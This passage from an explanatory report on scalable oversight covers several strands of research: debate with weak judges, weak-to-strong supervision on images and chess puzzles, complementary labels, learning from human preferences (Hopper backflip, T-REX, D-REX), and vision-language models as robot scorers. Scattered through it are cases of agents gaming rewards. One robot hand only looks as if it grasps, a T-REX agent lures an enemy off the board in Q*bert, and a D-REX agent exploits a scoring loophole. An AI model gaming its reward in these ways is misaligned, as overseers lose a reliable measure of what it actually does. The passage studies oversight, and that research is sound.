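*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes one success. The problem was to construct a tree, a branching diagram of $n$ points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number $s$. The proposed program rejected a request only if $s$ was smaller than $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and offered a test in which $n$ and $s$ are both 3, which the program should have rejected because the smallest possible total is then 5. The judge worked this out for itself and changed its verdict.

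In one failed case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for an input of 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for 0 in the program, and it dismissed the objection with high confidence. The judge had all the evidence it needed but did not read the code carefully enough.

Judges sometimes relied on a critique instead of checking for themselves, which Elasky and colleagues call treating a critique as testimony. They reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking. In one of the pairings where debate did not help, the judge had checked in 67 to 82 per cent of these verdicts with a consultant, but in 16 to 31 per cent with a critic. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who heard a critic had checked in at least 91 per cent.

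A judge that can't see the image can check whether a description is consistent and whether the conclusion follows from it, but not whether the description matches the image, for example whether an umbrella is blue. This may be why the blind judge learned so little more from adding an opponent than from questioning the best expert alone.

One message may not be enough for every judge, either. Elasky and colleagues tested verdicts but did not train models on them, while *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports on models trained on an AI judge's verdicts. The critic could easily sway a weaker judge, but letting the first debater reply brought accuracy almost up to the stronger judge's level without a reply.

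The reply was also essential in the cat-or-dog game, because the story about the grass was plausible until the honest debater answered it. A critic of a computer program can put a complete test in a single message, but when the judge can't see the evidence, the debaters first have to narrow their disagreement to something one of them can reveal.

### What a description can carry

Descriptions work best for things that have names and places, such as an umbrella, a green eye or a drop of water. Adhikari and Lapata's debaters each wrote about 440 tokens (words or parts of words) over their two rounds, besides describing the picture. That is enough for the question about the umbrellas, because the question names the objects that matter. Debaters asked "Is this grip secure?" cannot tell from the question which of the thousands of details in the picture to describe.

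Exact positions are harder to put into words, and models that judge pictures are also poor at noticing them. *Seeing Isn't Believing* tested vision-language models as evaluators and found that they often missed small errors in spatial relations and in how the parts of a picture fit together. They did slightly better when comparing two outputs. Whether a finger holds a glass can depend on a few millimetres, so such a judge could miss the difference even in a clear photograph.

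A robot that learned to grip by practice may be unable to give debaters any explanation of its choices. Its trainers could ask a language model to defend the grip, but the debate would then test the model's skill at explaining grips rather than the robot's skill at choosing them. The judge might favor a worse grip because it came with a better explanation, just as Zou and colleagues' judge preferred the more informative answer about the park.

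Debaters arguing about a recording of the movement would need to find signs of whether the grip was holding, but would not need to know why the robot moved as it did. Adhikari and Lapata expect that debates about actions in a complex environment would need different guidelines from debates about pictures, and the questions in their experiments all came with a short list of possible answers. The recording would also have to contain the evidence. If the glass begins to slip beneath a fingertip, where neither the camera nor a sensor can detect it, the debaters will have no evidence of the slip until the glass falls.

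## Experiments: weak labels for images, chess puzzles and reward models

A supervisor can label a picture without describing it, so weak-to-strong supervision avoids the difficulty of describing a grip in words. It still has to work on students that see or move. Burns and colleagues tested it in 2023 on language benchmarks, chess puzzles, a reward model and photographs. The students in the first three tests were language models that read everything as text. Only the photograph test used students that had never dealt with language, and it is reported in a short appendix.

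### Photographs without class names

The supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes with 56.6 per cent accuracy. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method that trains a network, without labels, to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

Burns and colleagues trained only a linear output layer on top of the pretrained weights, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. On 10,000 other photographs, the weaker student scored 60.7 per cent and the stronger one 64.2. When trained on correct labels, they scored 63.7 and 74.9. Since AlexNet's own accuracy was 56.6 per cent, the weaker student's PGR is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6), or 0.58, and the stronger student's is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or 0.42.

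The stronger student gained more over AlexNet, 7.6 points compared with 4.1, but it also fell further short of its ceiling, by 10.7 points compared with 3.0. Two students are too few to show whether this pattern is general, but if it is, a robot far better than its supervisor would improve on the supervisor's labels and still leave much of its skill unused.

This is the paper's cleanest test of a skill outside language. The inputs were pixels, the outputs were class numbers, and the DINO students had never seen a class label before AlexNet's. A language model can often answer a question before anyone trains it to, because it has read similar questions with their answers. The DINO students could learn which class was which only from AlexNet's labels. They corrected some of AlexNet's mistakes, presumably because their pretraining had taught them to represent similar objects in similar ways.

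A network that compares image crops will learn to tell a teapot from a terrier, whether or not the difference matters to anyone, because the two look different in almost every crop. Grips may be harder to tell apart, since a firm grip and a loose one can look nearly the same. Freezing the students' weights may also have helped, since a linear layer can copy AlexNet's mistakes only as far as the existing features allow.

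### Later image experiments

*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more image tasks and reported students that did better than the same networks trained on correct labels. However, most of these students learned from both correct and weak labels. This shows that a weak model's labels can be useful extra information, but it doesn't help a supervisor who has no correct labels.

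Some of their students did learn from weak labels alone. On ImageNet photographs, the supervisor's accuracy was 80.36 per cent. The student, which had pretrained by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled pictures, reached 82.51 per cent and the ceiling model 83.53, for a PGR of 0.68. On photographs of more than 8,000 species, the supervisor scored 67.42 per cent, the student 71.99 and the ceiling model 75.28, for a PGR of 0.58. Training could change all of these students' weights, so a student can beat a weak supervisor without having its weights frozen.

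The supervisor's labels may have been more accurate than its scores, because Guo and colleagues built on knowledge distillation, in which a student usually learns from a teacher's outputs on the pictures the teacher trained on. A network makes fewer mistakes on those than on new ones. AlexNet, by contrast, labelled photographs from outside its training set. Guo and colleagues also proposed a version of the confidence loss that sets the balance between supervisor and student separately for each picture, but it improved on ordinary distillation by less than half a point in both tests.

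In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model trained on text as well as pictures, as the student. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web to represent a picture and its caption in similar ways, so a picture of a dog ends up close to the phrase "a photo of a dog". Li and colleagues used such phrases as starting prototypes for 345 classes, then adjusted the prototypes to bring CLIP's predictions closer to those of a small image network.

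The table gives accuracy in per cent for six kinds of picture. For comparison, two columns give results for students that learned an ordinary output layer instead of prototypes. "Best guess" students were trained only on the class the supervisor rated most likely, and "probabilities" students were trained on the probability it assigned to every class.

| Pictures | Supervisor | Best guess | Probabilities | Prototypes | Ceiling |
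|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.2 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| Infographics | 31.7 | 30.6 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| Paintings | 67.9 | 64.9 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| Quick drawings | 46.7 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| Photographs | 85.1 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Sketches | 52.3 | 55.3 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 66.6 |

Students that learned the supervisor's probabilities beat it on five of the six kinds of picture, while those that learned only its best guesses did worse than it on five. A human scorer who only says which of two grips is better is also giving best guesses, so asking how sure the scorer is might make the labels more useful.

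Prototypes recovered between 75 and 90 per cent of the gap on clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. On photographs there was almost no gap to recover. On quick drawings from an online game, prototypes recovered only 39 per cent and did slightly worse than an ordinary output layer. Li and colleagues note that CLIP is also poor at recognising these drawings from the class names alone. The method seems to work best where the student can already match class names to images, so these results are weaker evidence about skills that have no names.

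In another of their tests, five supervisors whose accuracy on clip art ranged from 51.3 to 69.5 per cent produced students that all scored between 71.8 and 72.5. Since the students' scores depended so little on their supervisors, these students, too, were probably relying mostly on their own idea of each class. That helps if the student's idea is right, but if a robot's idea of a good grip differed from its owner's, the owner's labels might do little to change it.

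The confidence loss could make results worse. When Li and colleagues used it to train an output layer, accuracy fell to 18.4 per cent on infographics and 30.6 per cent on quick drawings, far below the supervisor's own scores. CLIP was weak on both kinds of picture, so the loss probably reinforced its mistakes.

Two NeurIPS 2025 papers found that students can lose their advantage when conditions change. One of them, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), reports that ordinary weak-to-strong training often leaves the student worse than its supervisors when the data differ from what the supervisors were trained on. The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each while the student trains. On shifted data, RAVEN beat other methods by more than 30 per cent in tests covering images, text and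 preferences, and it gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would face a similar shift, although its trainers might not have several supervisors whose errors differ.

In *Robust SuperAlignment*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial pictures, which contain small changes designed to fool a network. They found that a vision-language model typically does not learn its supervisor's resistance to such pictures, because its training pictures include none. They propose a way to pass on the resistance without correct labels, by giving some of the supervisor's guidance more weight and refining the rest. Judging a student by its average accuracy alone can therefore mislead, since a student can beat its supervisor on ordinary pictures and still be easier to fool.

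### Chess puzzles as text

In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, the students were language models from the GPT-4 family, and each puzzle was a list of the moves that had led to the position. The models saw no board, so their task differed from that of a grandmaster who sees the right move at a glance, which looks like a perceptual skill. In one easy example, the list ends with White's 22nd move, and the model has to write Black's reply, a queen capture that gives check. The models' pretraining data also contained games in this format, all between players rated 1800 or higher, which is a strong club level.

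The weak supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then predicted the best first move for another 50,000. The student trained on those predictions, and Burns and colleagues measured how often it found the correct first move in 5,000 new puzzles. They had turned the language benchmarks into yes-or-no questions, but chess required the student to generate a move, and in that respect it is closer to controlling a robot.

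The PGR could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, the PGR on chess puzzles fell as the student grew, whereas on the language benchmarks it rose. Larger students had more chess ability, but training on the weak supervisor's moves elicited a smaller share of it.

Burns and colleagues also tested models zero-shot, meaning without training them on any of the chess puzzles. Several students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the zero-shot model of the same size, so they would have been better off without the labels. The PGR does not reveal this, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the same model before training. Suppose the supervisor solves 20 per cent of puzzles, the student 40 before training and the ceiling model 60. If weak labels lower the student's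 score to 35, its PGR is still (35 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.375. Trainers of a robot that already grips well would therefore need to test it before and after it learned from a weaker scorer.

A supervisor may also label easy cases reliably but be unable to label hard ones. To study this, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, with rating cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The models improved on average, often even on puzzles above the cutoff, rated up to 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

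### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Weak labels worked better across small gaps, so Burns and colleagues tried dividing a large gap into several small ones. In this method, called bootstrapping, the weakest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one. Once trained, the larger model labels new puzzles for the next size up, and so on to the largest. They put two models between the original supervisor and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

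An example with invented numbers shows why this could help. Suppose four models would solve 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of puzzles after training on correct labels, and that each small step recovers half of the gap, but a jump from the smallest model to the largest recovers only a tenth. If the smallest model supervises the largest directly, the largest solves 26 per cent. If each model supervises the next one up, the second solves 30 per cent, the third 45 and the largest 62.5.

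In the experiment, bootstrapping raised the PGR, most of all for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas with direct training it had levelled off. But in preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with reward models. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a wider gap between supervisor and student had not lowered the PGR in those tests to begin with.

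For a robot, the equivalent would be a series of controllers, each slightly more skilled than the last, with a person supervising only the first. Keeping the differences in skill small would not remove errors that every controller could learn to predict. If the person always marked down grips that hold a glass from below, the first controller could learn to mark them down too and teach the next controller the same error.

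### Choosing which chess labels to trust

Uzunoğlu and colleagues returned to chess puzzles in 2026 to test a filter that keeps only the labels it scores as most trustworthy. They used two families of language models, Qwen3 and OLMo2, and the smallest model in each family labelled the puzzles. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that each model solved. The students in the last three columns trained on equal numbers of puzzles.

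| Student | Supervisor | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 6.9 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion weights | 28.5 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion weights | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The larger Qwen3 student did better with filtered weak labels than with correct ones, giving a PGR of 1.13. The larger OLMo2 student recovered only half of its gap, although its supervisor was four times as accurate as Qwen3's. A supervisor's accuracy on the task evidently does not determine how much of the gap its student will recover.

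The untrained models scored 0 in these tests, so the trained students could not compare poorly with their zero-shot scores, as some of the GPT-4 students did. But a score of 0 may only mean that the models did not yet answer in the required form. The larger Qwen3 student solved 38.1 per cent of puzzles after training on random labels from a supervisor that solved 6.9 per cent. If most of those labels were wrong, they are very unlikely to have taught it to play well. It may have learned the answer format from them and how to find the moves from pretraining.

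A student trained on weak labels can beat one trained on correct labels if its puzzles are better chosen. To test how much the choice mattered, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles the filter had selected but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions. The larger Qwen3 student then solved 43.6 per cent, almost the same as before, so the gain came mainly from the choice of puzzles. The filter preferred easier puzzles, but this does not fully explain the gain, because a random selection of equally easy puzzles did not help the larger students.

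Some official solutions were also not the best moves. About 5 per cent of the labels that passed the filter disagreed with the official solution. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked these with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, many of the supervisor's moves were at least as good, and 66.1 per cent of them led to a forced win. An apparent error by the supervisor may therefore be a fault in the answer key. This could happen often with movement, since there are usually several good ways to pick up a glass and a demonstration shows only one.

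The filter also made bootstrapping more effective. In a chain of Qwen3 models from the smallest to the largest, the largest reached 48.2 per cent with filtering at each step and 39.1 without it. It reached 44.1 when it learned directly from the smallest. But the filter itself learned from puzzles with known solutions. In a separate test, it ranked a right label above a wrong one 76 per cent of the time after 100 solved puzzles and 84 per cent after 1,000. It reached 96 per cent after 50,000, though a trainer with that many correct labels would hardly need a weak supervisor.

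### Reward models for chat

A chatbot's reward model scores its responses during training, just as a reward model scored a simulated robot's movements while it learned to do a backflip. If weak labels could produce a good reward model for chat, they might also produce one for robot grips.

Burns and colleagues used the comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. Each example was a conversation followed by two possible replies, and the correct label was the reply a human rater had preferred. The student scored each reply separately, given the conversation, and the two scores determined its prediction in the same way as for the backflip clips.

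The reward model results were the worst in the paper. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10 per cent and almost never exceeded 20 per cent, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues list as an open question why the results on language benchmarks were so much better.

Generative finetuning improved the reward model results. Before the student saw any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people had preferred. This is meant to make the qualities that distinguish replies more prominent in the student's representation. It raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combining it with stopping training at the best moment brought the PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent, but finding that moment required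 correct labels.

The extra training could in principle suit a robot, which might first learn to predict unlabelled recordings of grips and then learn from a scorer's preferences. However, some of the chat replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from them what a good reply looks like. Recordings of a skilled robot could similarly show what a good grip looks like, but only if such a robot already existed.

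Burns and colleagues measured only how often the reward model chose the right reply, and did not train a chatbot against it. Their test leaves out a large part of the problem, because training pushes an agent toward whatever scores highest, including outputs that the reward model overrates. A reward model that is right about most pairs of ordinary grips may still give its highest score to an odd grip that no scorer ever saw. The consultant in the pixel experiments found such weak spots in its judge just by searching through combinations of cells.

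The correct labels for ImageNet identify what a photograph shows, while those for the reward model record what human raters preferred. A student that reached the ceiling on the reward model task would therefore have matched human raters, not surpassed them. The reward model experiment tests whether a small model's labels can bring out a large model's knowledge of human taste, but not whether human labels can bring out knowledge that the raters lacked.

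### What the students had already seen

Burns and colleagues use the term "pretraining leakage" for a problem that affects most of their tests. If the student's pretraining data already includes examples of people performing the task, weak labels only have to bring out what the student has learned. For example, GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly includes simple science questions like those in one of the benchmarks. It would not include examples of an ability beyond the human level, so such an ability could be harder to bring out.

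By this standard, the experiments with photographs are the most informative about skills outside language. The two DINO students were pretrained without labels or captions, and both recovered a substantial share of the gap. Human choices still shaped their pretraining, since people took the photographs and usually chose a subject, but nobody had shown the students the task itself.

Finding the right move in a chess puzzle takes skill that most players could not put into words, and the student must produce that move. But the students had already been trained on many games by strong players, written in the same notation as the puzzles. Those games did not always contain the best moves, so solving the puzzles took somewhat more than imitation. Researchers have not yet given weak labels to a student like AlphaZero, which learned chess from the board by playing against itself.

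Of the three experiments, the one on reward modelling is the least informative about perception and movement, because both the replies and the reasons for preferring one are linguistic. It is still relevant because a reward model plays the same role for a robot as for a chatbot. The poor results are a reason for caution, but a reward model for a robot's grips would rely on a different kind of pretraining and might do better or worse.

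The RL-100 robot, which learned partly from human demonstrations, shows how leakage might affect movement. Weak labels might easily bring out what it learned from those demonstrations. The part of its skill that exceeds its demonstrators' came from practice, so it is more like the DINO students' knowledge. The students' results give some hope that weak labels could bring out that part too. But people name the object in a photograph better than AlexNet or either student, so even this experiment didn't test a skill beyond human ability.

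### Correct labels in every test

The experimenters needed correct labels both to create the weak supervisors and to measure success. AlexNet had learned from correctly labelled photographs, and the small chess models from solved puzzles. These supervisors were therefore trained for the right goal, and only their limited ability held them back. A human scorer may instead have a mistaken idea of what makes a grip safe, which could lead to more consistent errors.

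Burns and colleagues also used correct labels to find out which method worked best. The confidence loss was best on language tasks, bootstrapping on chess, and generative finetuning on reward models. No method worked everywhere. They checked their students against the right answers many times while developing these methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Li and colleagues were stricter in one respect, because they used weak labels to choose their training settings. A trainer without correct labels could not have known that the confidence loss would improve results on language tasks but worsen them on infographics.

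Physical tests, such as pulling on the glass, could provide some of the missing labels for robots. They would be less useful when damage appears only after months of wear, or when the test is too dangerous.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Experts who cannot identify the right answer can sometimes rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist who does not recognise a disease may still be sure that it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from these judgments, called "complementary labels". The experts do not have to argue for their judgments or listen to anyone else's arguments.

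Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers and a different expert is responsible for each. The trainers pick an expert at random and ask whether that expert's answer is the right one. If the expert says no, they have a complementary label. A system that answers correctly will never choose the answer that the expert ruled out. A system that answers wrongly will choose it one time in $K-1$ on average, because the ruled-out answer is a random one of the wrong answers. If $q$ is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, its accuracy is therefore approximately

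$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four possible answers and a $q$ of 90 per cent, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. The expert must be chosen at random, because if experts ruled out only obviously wrong answers, a mediocre system would avoid nearly all of them and look better than it was.

A complementary label carries less information than a correct one, so an equally precise estimate takes $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many labels, or about four times as many in this example. With 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20 per cent, it would take 71 times as many.

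Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide training, by scoring candidate designs in an automatic search for better ways to combine calls to a language model. The search found designs that beat human-devised ones on three benchmarks, covering science, mathematics and medical abstracts. However, the researchers generated the complementary labels from known answers, without specialists, so the experiments do not show how often real experts would rule out a correct answer.

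The method needs a list of possible answers. A robot's movements don't form such a list, but the causes of a failed movement might. Yin and colleagues give the example of a software fault that nobody can locate, where the engineers responsible for each component can at least say that the fault is not in theirs. If a robot dropped a glass, specialists in its motors, cameras and touch sensors could rule out their own components in the same way. Their answers would help measure how well an AI system diagnoses the failure, but not how well it holds a glass.

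## Experiments: training robots and simulated bodies on weak feedback

Movements are harder to label than photographs because they consist of hundreds of actions, and few supervisors could name the right one at every moment. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed that supervisors don't have to. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip by having people pick the better of two clips. Demonstrating the backflip would have been hard, because a person would have had to steer every joint of a body quite unlike their own.

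### Learning a backflip from clips

Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more frequent. The reward came from the latest version of the reward model.
2. A program took pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who picked the better clip, marked the two as equal or skipped the pair.
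3. The reward model trained on all the answers collected so far.

The reward model's prediction of the person's choice depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, since the formula for it can also be written as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If the first clip's total is higher by 1, the model assigns a probability of 73 per cent to the person preferring it. If the person picks the second clip instead, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, compared with 0.31 if they had picked the first. Training then lowers the rewards for moments in the first clip and raises those for moments in the second. Because each total is a sum of rewards for single moments, the model learns to score every moment even though the person only compares clips.

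The agent learned to backflip from 900 human comparisons of video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during training. The clips covered at most one of those hours, and the reward model scored the rest. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

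On eight standard tasks with simulated bodies, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With Ant, a four-legged body, the human comparisons worked better than artificial ones computed from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues think this was because they had asked the raters to prefer an upright body.

The method works because judging a backflip is much easier than producing one. The person only has to recognise progress, while the agent learns by practising which joint to bend when, which the comparisons don't specify. The person is a weak performer but a good judge, so the experiment does not test what happens when the judgement is weak too. OpenAI acknowledges that the result can only be as good as the person's sense of what looks right, and mentions a robot hand that learned only to look as if it were grasping an object.

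People also gave more consistent answers when they compared clips than when they scored each clip. Clips of one or two seconds were much more useful than single frames, but they do not suit every task. In the video game Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because such short clips were confusing. Short clips could also be a problem when judging a robot's grip on a wet glass, if the grip holds for two seconds and slips in the third.

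### Surpassing poor demonstrators

When people can perform a task only badly, an agent that copies their actions will usually do about as badly. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns from a person's ranking of bad attempts from worst to best. A reward model learns to give higher-ranked attempts a higher total reward, using the same formula as for the backflip clips, and a new agent then trains to maximize this reward.

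Suppose three attempts at running cover one, two and three metres, and are ranked in that order from worst to best. A reward model could fit the ranking by rewarding forward speed. That reward has no limit at three metres, so an agent that follows it can run much farther than any demonstrator.

In the main tests, partly trained agents supplied the demonstrations, which the researchers ranked by true score. With Hopper and HalfCheetah, a running body, agents trained with T-REX travelled significantly farther than the best demonstration, however poor the demonstrations were. With Ant, the learned reward matched the true one less closely, and in one of two tests the new agent did worse than its demonstrators. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, although the researchers hid the score from the reward model. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the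 best demonstration.

In the eighth game, Hero, T-REX scored nothing, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. A high score could also be misleading. In Q*bert, T-REX averaged over 32,000 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but its reward model predicted the quality of play poorly. The agent had found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained.

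In a test with Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of ranked pairs. Brown and colleagues created these errors by randomly swapping neighbouring attempts, so the test is little evidence of how T-REX would handle a person who consistently ranks the better kind of grip lower. In that case the reward model would extrapolate from the mistake, and the agent could end up farther from a good grip than any demonstration.

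A more realistic test used paid online workers. Six workers compared each pair of Atari videos after reading a short description of the game, and their most common answer became the label. These labels were wrong for 12 to 37 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrators in five of the eight games.

### Rankings made from noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for anyone to rank the attempts. Its method, D-REX, trains an agent to copy the demonstrator, then replaces varying fractions of the agent's actions with random ones. The agent should do worse as more of its actions are random, so D-REX ranks attempts with fewer random actions higher, and T-REX can learn from that ranking.

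D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except the game Pong. The margin was 77 per cent with Hopper and 418 per cent with HalfCheetah. In Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

The same paper proves a condition under which a learner is certain to surpass its demonstrator. Let $J^*$ be the highest total reward that any agent could earn and $J_D$ the demonstrator's average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's largest error in any situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner does better than the demonstrator if

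$$J^* - J_D > \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\varepsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learner's behaviour still is from the best possible behaviour. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, a perfect agent earns 100. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the last term is 2. A demonstrator who earns 90 leaves room for the guarantee, while one who earns 99 does not, so the theorem covers poor demonstrators more easily than good ones.

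The condition uses the largest error rather than the average. If the reward model is accurate about every grip except one, which it overrates by 0.5, the last term grows to 100 and the guarantee no longer applies. This worst case matters in practice because reinforcement learning pushes the robot towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Brown and colleagues also show why rankings are so informative. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a comparison rules out every weighting that would have reversed it. A random comparison rules out half of the remaining weightings on average, so seven would rule out about 99 per cent, although real comparisons overlap and rule out fewer.

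### How this differs from weak-to-strong supervision

T-REX and D-REX resemble weak-to-strong supervision in that the student surpasses the source of its training data. But the T-REX agents had no pretraining and became skilled through practice guided by a reward model, whereas in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the labels brought out abilities that the student had largely acquired in pretraining.

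The supervision in these experiments is also weak in a different way from weak-to-strong supervision, where the judgement itself is unreliable. T-REX had bad demonstrations but mostly correct rankings, and D-REX replaced the rankings with an assumption about noise. A person who fumbles with a remote-controlled gripper could provide the same kind of data if they can tell which of their attempts went better. Of the T-REX tests, the one with online workers comes closest to weak-to-strong supervision.

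D-REX's assumption that more noise makes performance worse might fail for a robot. If an arm has jammed, a random push may free it, so that a noisier attempt succeeds where a cleaner one fails. *Imitating the Imperfect*, a November 2026 paper on learning from demonstrators of mixed skill, objects more generally that noise may not steadily worsen performance in complex tasks. It proposes a method that infers each demonstrator's skill from the data and needs neither rankings nor added noise. It also points out that T-REX and D-REX train the agent on a fixed reward model, which can go wrong when the agent reaches situations that the demonstrations did not contain.

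### Learning from a weak agent's attempts

The text-based simulations of Ye and colleagues came closer to the set-up of Burns and colleagues, because a weak model supplied whole sequences of actions. The weak model had 7 billion weights, and the student was a related model with 13 billion. The agents needed no motor skill even in the household tasks, where an agent read a description of a kitchen and wrote its next action.

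A program merged the weak agent's attempts at each task into a tree. Two attempts shared a branch as long as the agent took the same actions in similar situations, and split where its actions began to differ. Ye and colleagues tried two ways of training a student on the tree. In one, the student learned to prefer the better continuation at each split. In the other, a program searched the tree for the sequence of actions with the best record, and the student imitated it.

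The table shows the average reward out of 100. "Expert imitation" means training on expert demonstrations. The last row shows a strong model that also learned to prefer the experts' attempts to its own.

| Model and training | Shopping | Science | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, expert imitation | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong, preferences from tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong, best path from tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
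| Strong, expert imitation | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong, expert preferences | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The best-path students have a PGR of 0.88, 1.08 and 0.89 if the last row is the strong ceiling, and 2.5, 1.4 and 1.9 if the fourth row is. Both rows show a strong model that learned from experts, so it is not obvious which to use. With either ceiling, the students learned a great deal from a weaker agent's attempts.

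But the simulations scored the attempts, so the weak agent supplied experience and not judgement. The result is closer to T-REX with accurate rankings than to training with a scorer who misjudges grips. It suggests that failures are worth keeping when somebody can identify them reliably. The choice of attempts to compare also matters. In a test with another student on the household tasks, comparing attempts that shared a beginning and then diverged raised the reward from 59.7 to 61.9, while comparing randomly matched attempts raised it only to 60.4.

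Applying this to a robot would require a new way to build the tree. The program merged two steps only if the written actions were identical. A robot never applies exactly the same force twice, so researchers would have to decide how similar two movements must be to count as the same.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small language model, the teacher, before and after reinforcement learning. It then transfers the change to student models without making them copy the teacher's behaviour. Two of the three students were already better than the trained teacher. The results suggest that the change contains a direction of improvement that other models can reuse.

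Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use the teacher's change only to speed up the student's own training. A verifier, which is a program that checks answers, supplies the reward. If $g$ is the adjustment that this reward calls for and $d$ is the direction in which the teacher changed, the student makes the adjustment

$$\tilde{g} = g + \lambda\,(d \cdot g)\,d$$

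where $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher counts. If $g$ is (3, 4), $d$ is (1, 0) and $\lambda$ is 1, the result is (6, 4), so the student moves faster along the teacher's direction and as before along the other. If $g$ is zero, so is the result, which means that the teacher cannot push the student anywhere by itself. The student reached its teacher's level with 33 to 67 per cent fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning needed, and then went on to surpass it.

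The tasks were mathematics, logic, programming and questions about images that the models could answer with visual tools. A small robot controller could conceivably speed up a larger one's training in the same way. The training would still depend on a verifier, and there is no dependable one for judging a grip on a wet glass.

### Vision-language models as robot scorers

A robot may need thousands of practice runs, and scoring them all by hand is tedious. Vision-language models can score them instead by comparing a video of each run with the written instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate such scores are. They had 22 models grade 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect), then compared the results with grades that people had checked.

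The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69 grades on average. GPT-5 was off by 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically on robot data, by 0.91. The worst of the 22 models was off by 1.61. Errors also differed greatly between laboratories. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 on videos from one robot laboratory and by 1.37 on videos from another.

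Lee and colleagues then trained their own scorer, RoboReward 8B, which was off by 0.67. Their main difficulty was that collections of robot videos contain few failures. They created more by changing the instructions paired with videos and by cutting successful videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the new instruction is to put it on a shelf. Leaving out both kinds of artificial failure raised the error of a smaller version of the scorer from 0.85 to 1.45.

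Next they used the scores to train a robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a towel and, in a separate task, to open a drawer. The table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded after training with each source of reward.

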